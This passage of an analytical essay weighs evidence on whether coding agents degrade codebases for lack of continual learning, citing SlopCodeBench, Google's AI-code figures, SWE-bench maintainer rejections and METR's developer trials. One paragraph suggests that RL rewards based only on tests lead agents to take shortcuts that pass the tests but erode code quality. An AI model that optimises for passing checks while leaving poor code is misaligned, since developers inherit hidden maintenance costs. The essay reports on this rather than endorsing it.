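Telling agents to write clean code helped at the start. The best instructions lowered initial erosion by as much as 62% and verbosity by about a third. Quality then declined at the same rate as it did without the instructions. The instructions also raised the cost of a stage by 12% on average and lowered the share of correct solutions by 2.3 percentage points.

Defenders of the argument have a good explanation for this. A person who has had to squeeze a fourth feature into the same function gets tired of it and reorganises the code. The agent comes to the function each time as if someone else had written it, and adding another branch is always the quickest solution. It never experiences the problems its habits cause, so nothing prompts it to change them.

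But the agent can see the function, and a good engineer would object to it even after just joining the project. Training may be a better explanation. In the reinforcement learning run that Mehta and colleagues described, the reward depended entirely on tests, so a model got no reward for leaving the code easy to change. With the same training, a model might keep taking shortcuts even if it perfectly remembered its earlier ones.

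SlopCodeBench doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it removes the earlier conversation for every agent. Running the same model with its full history, or with notes on why it chose each design, would show whether erosion still rises by as much. Li, Verma and colleagues gave frozen models notes in chains of coding tasks and found a modest improvement, but they measured success and effort, not the state of the code. The newest models in Orlanski and colleagues' main comparison are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and a newer model might make better design decisions without any memory.

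### How much people still contribute

Google says AI now writes 75% of its new code, up from 50% in October 2025 and 25% in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Human developers review this code. Google also says that agents and developers working together completed a complex migration of existing code to a new system six times as fast as they could have a year earlier.

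The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the job it does. *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

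This figure is consistent with the argument, since an agent that had learned the project would presumably need less steering. But it is also consistent with every other explanation in the table at the start of this section. A developer might step in because the agent misunderstood the design, because she hadn't said clearly what she wanted, or because she changed her mind when she saw the first version. Brooks would have expected developers to change their minds whoever wrote the code. If Google published the reasons for even a few hundred interventions, they would be more informative than the total.

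*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. Their objections included poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions. Newcomers don't know these conventions, but a developer whose first change is rejected for breaking one will usually remember it. A written rule or an automatic check can give a fixed-weight agent the same convention. Poor code quality need not come from unfamiliarity, because an agent can write a needlessly complicated function even in a project it knows well.

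In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR thought that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects was one likely reason the AI tools slowed them down, along with unwritten context that the models didn't have. This is some of the best evidence for the argument that software development requires continual learning, because the developers had five years of on-the-job learning that the models lacked. When an agent's suggestion ignored something everyone on the project knew, the developer had to find and fix the problem, and could often have written the code sooner alone. The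 large size of the projects and the many ordinary mistakes made by models of the time probably also contributed. Developers accepted fewer than half of the models' suggestions.

METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time to finish tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the tasks where it would have helped most.

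If the change is real, fixed-weight agents went from slowing down developers who knew their projects very well to speeding them up, even though the agents hadn't spent years learning those projects. Better reasoning and search probably let the agents recover more context in each session, though the developers had also had another year to learn to use them. Both trials timed individual tasks, so they can't show how easy the code was to work with a year later.
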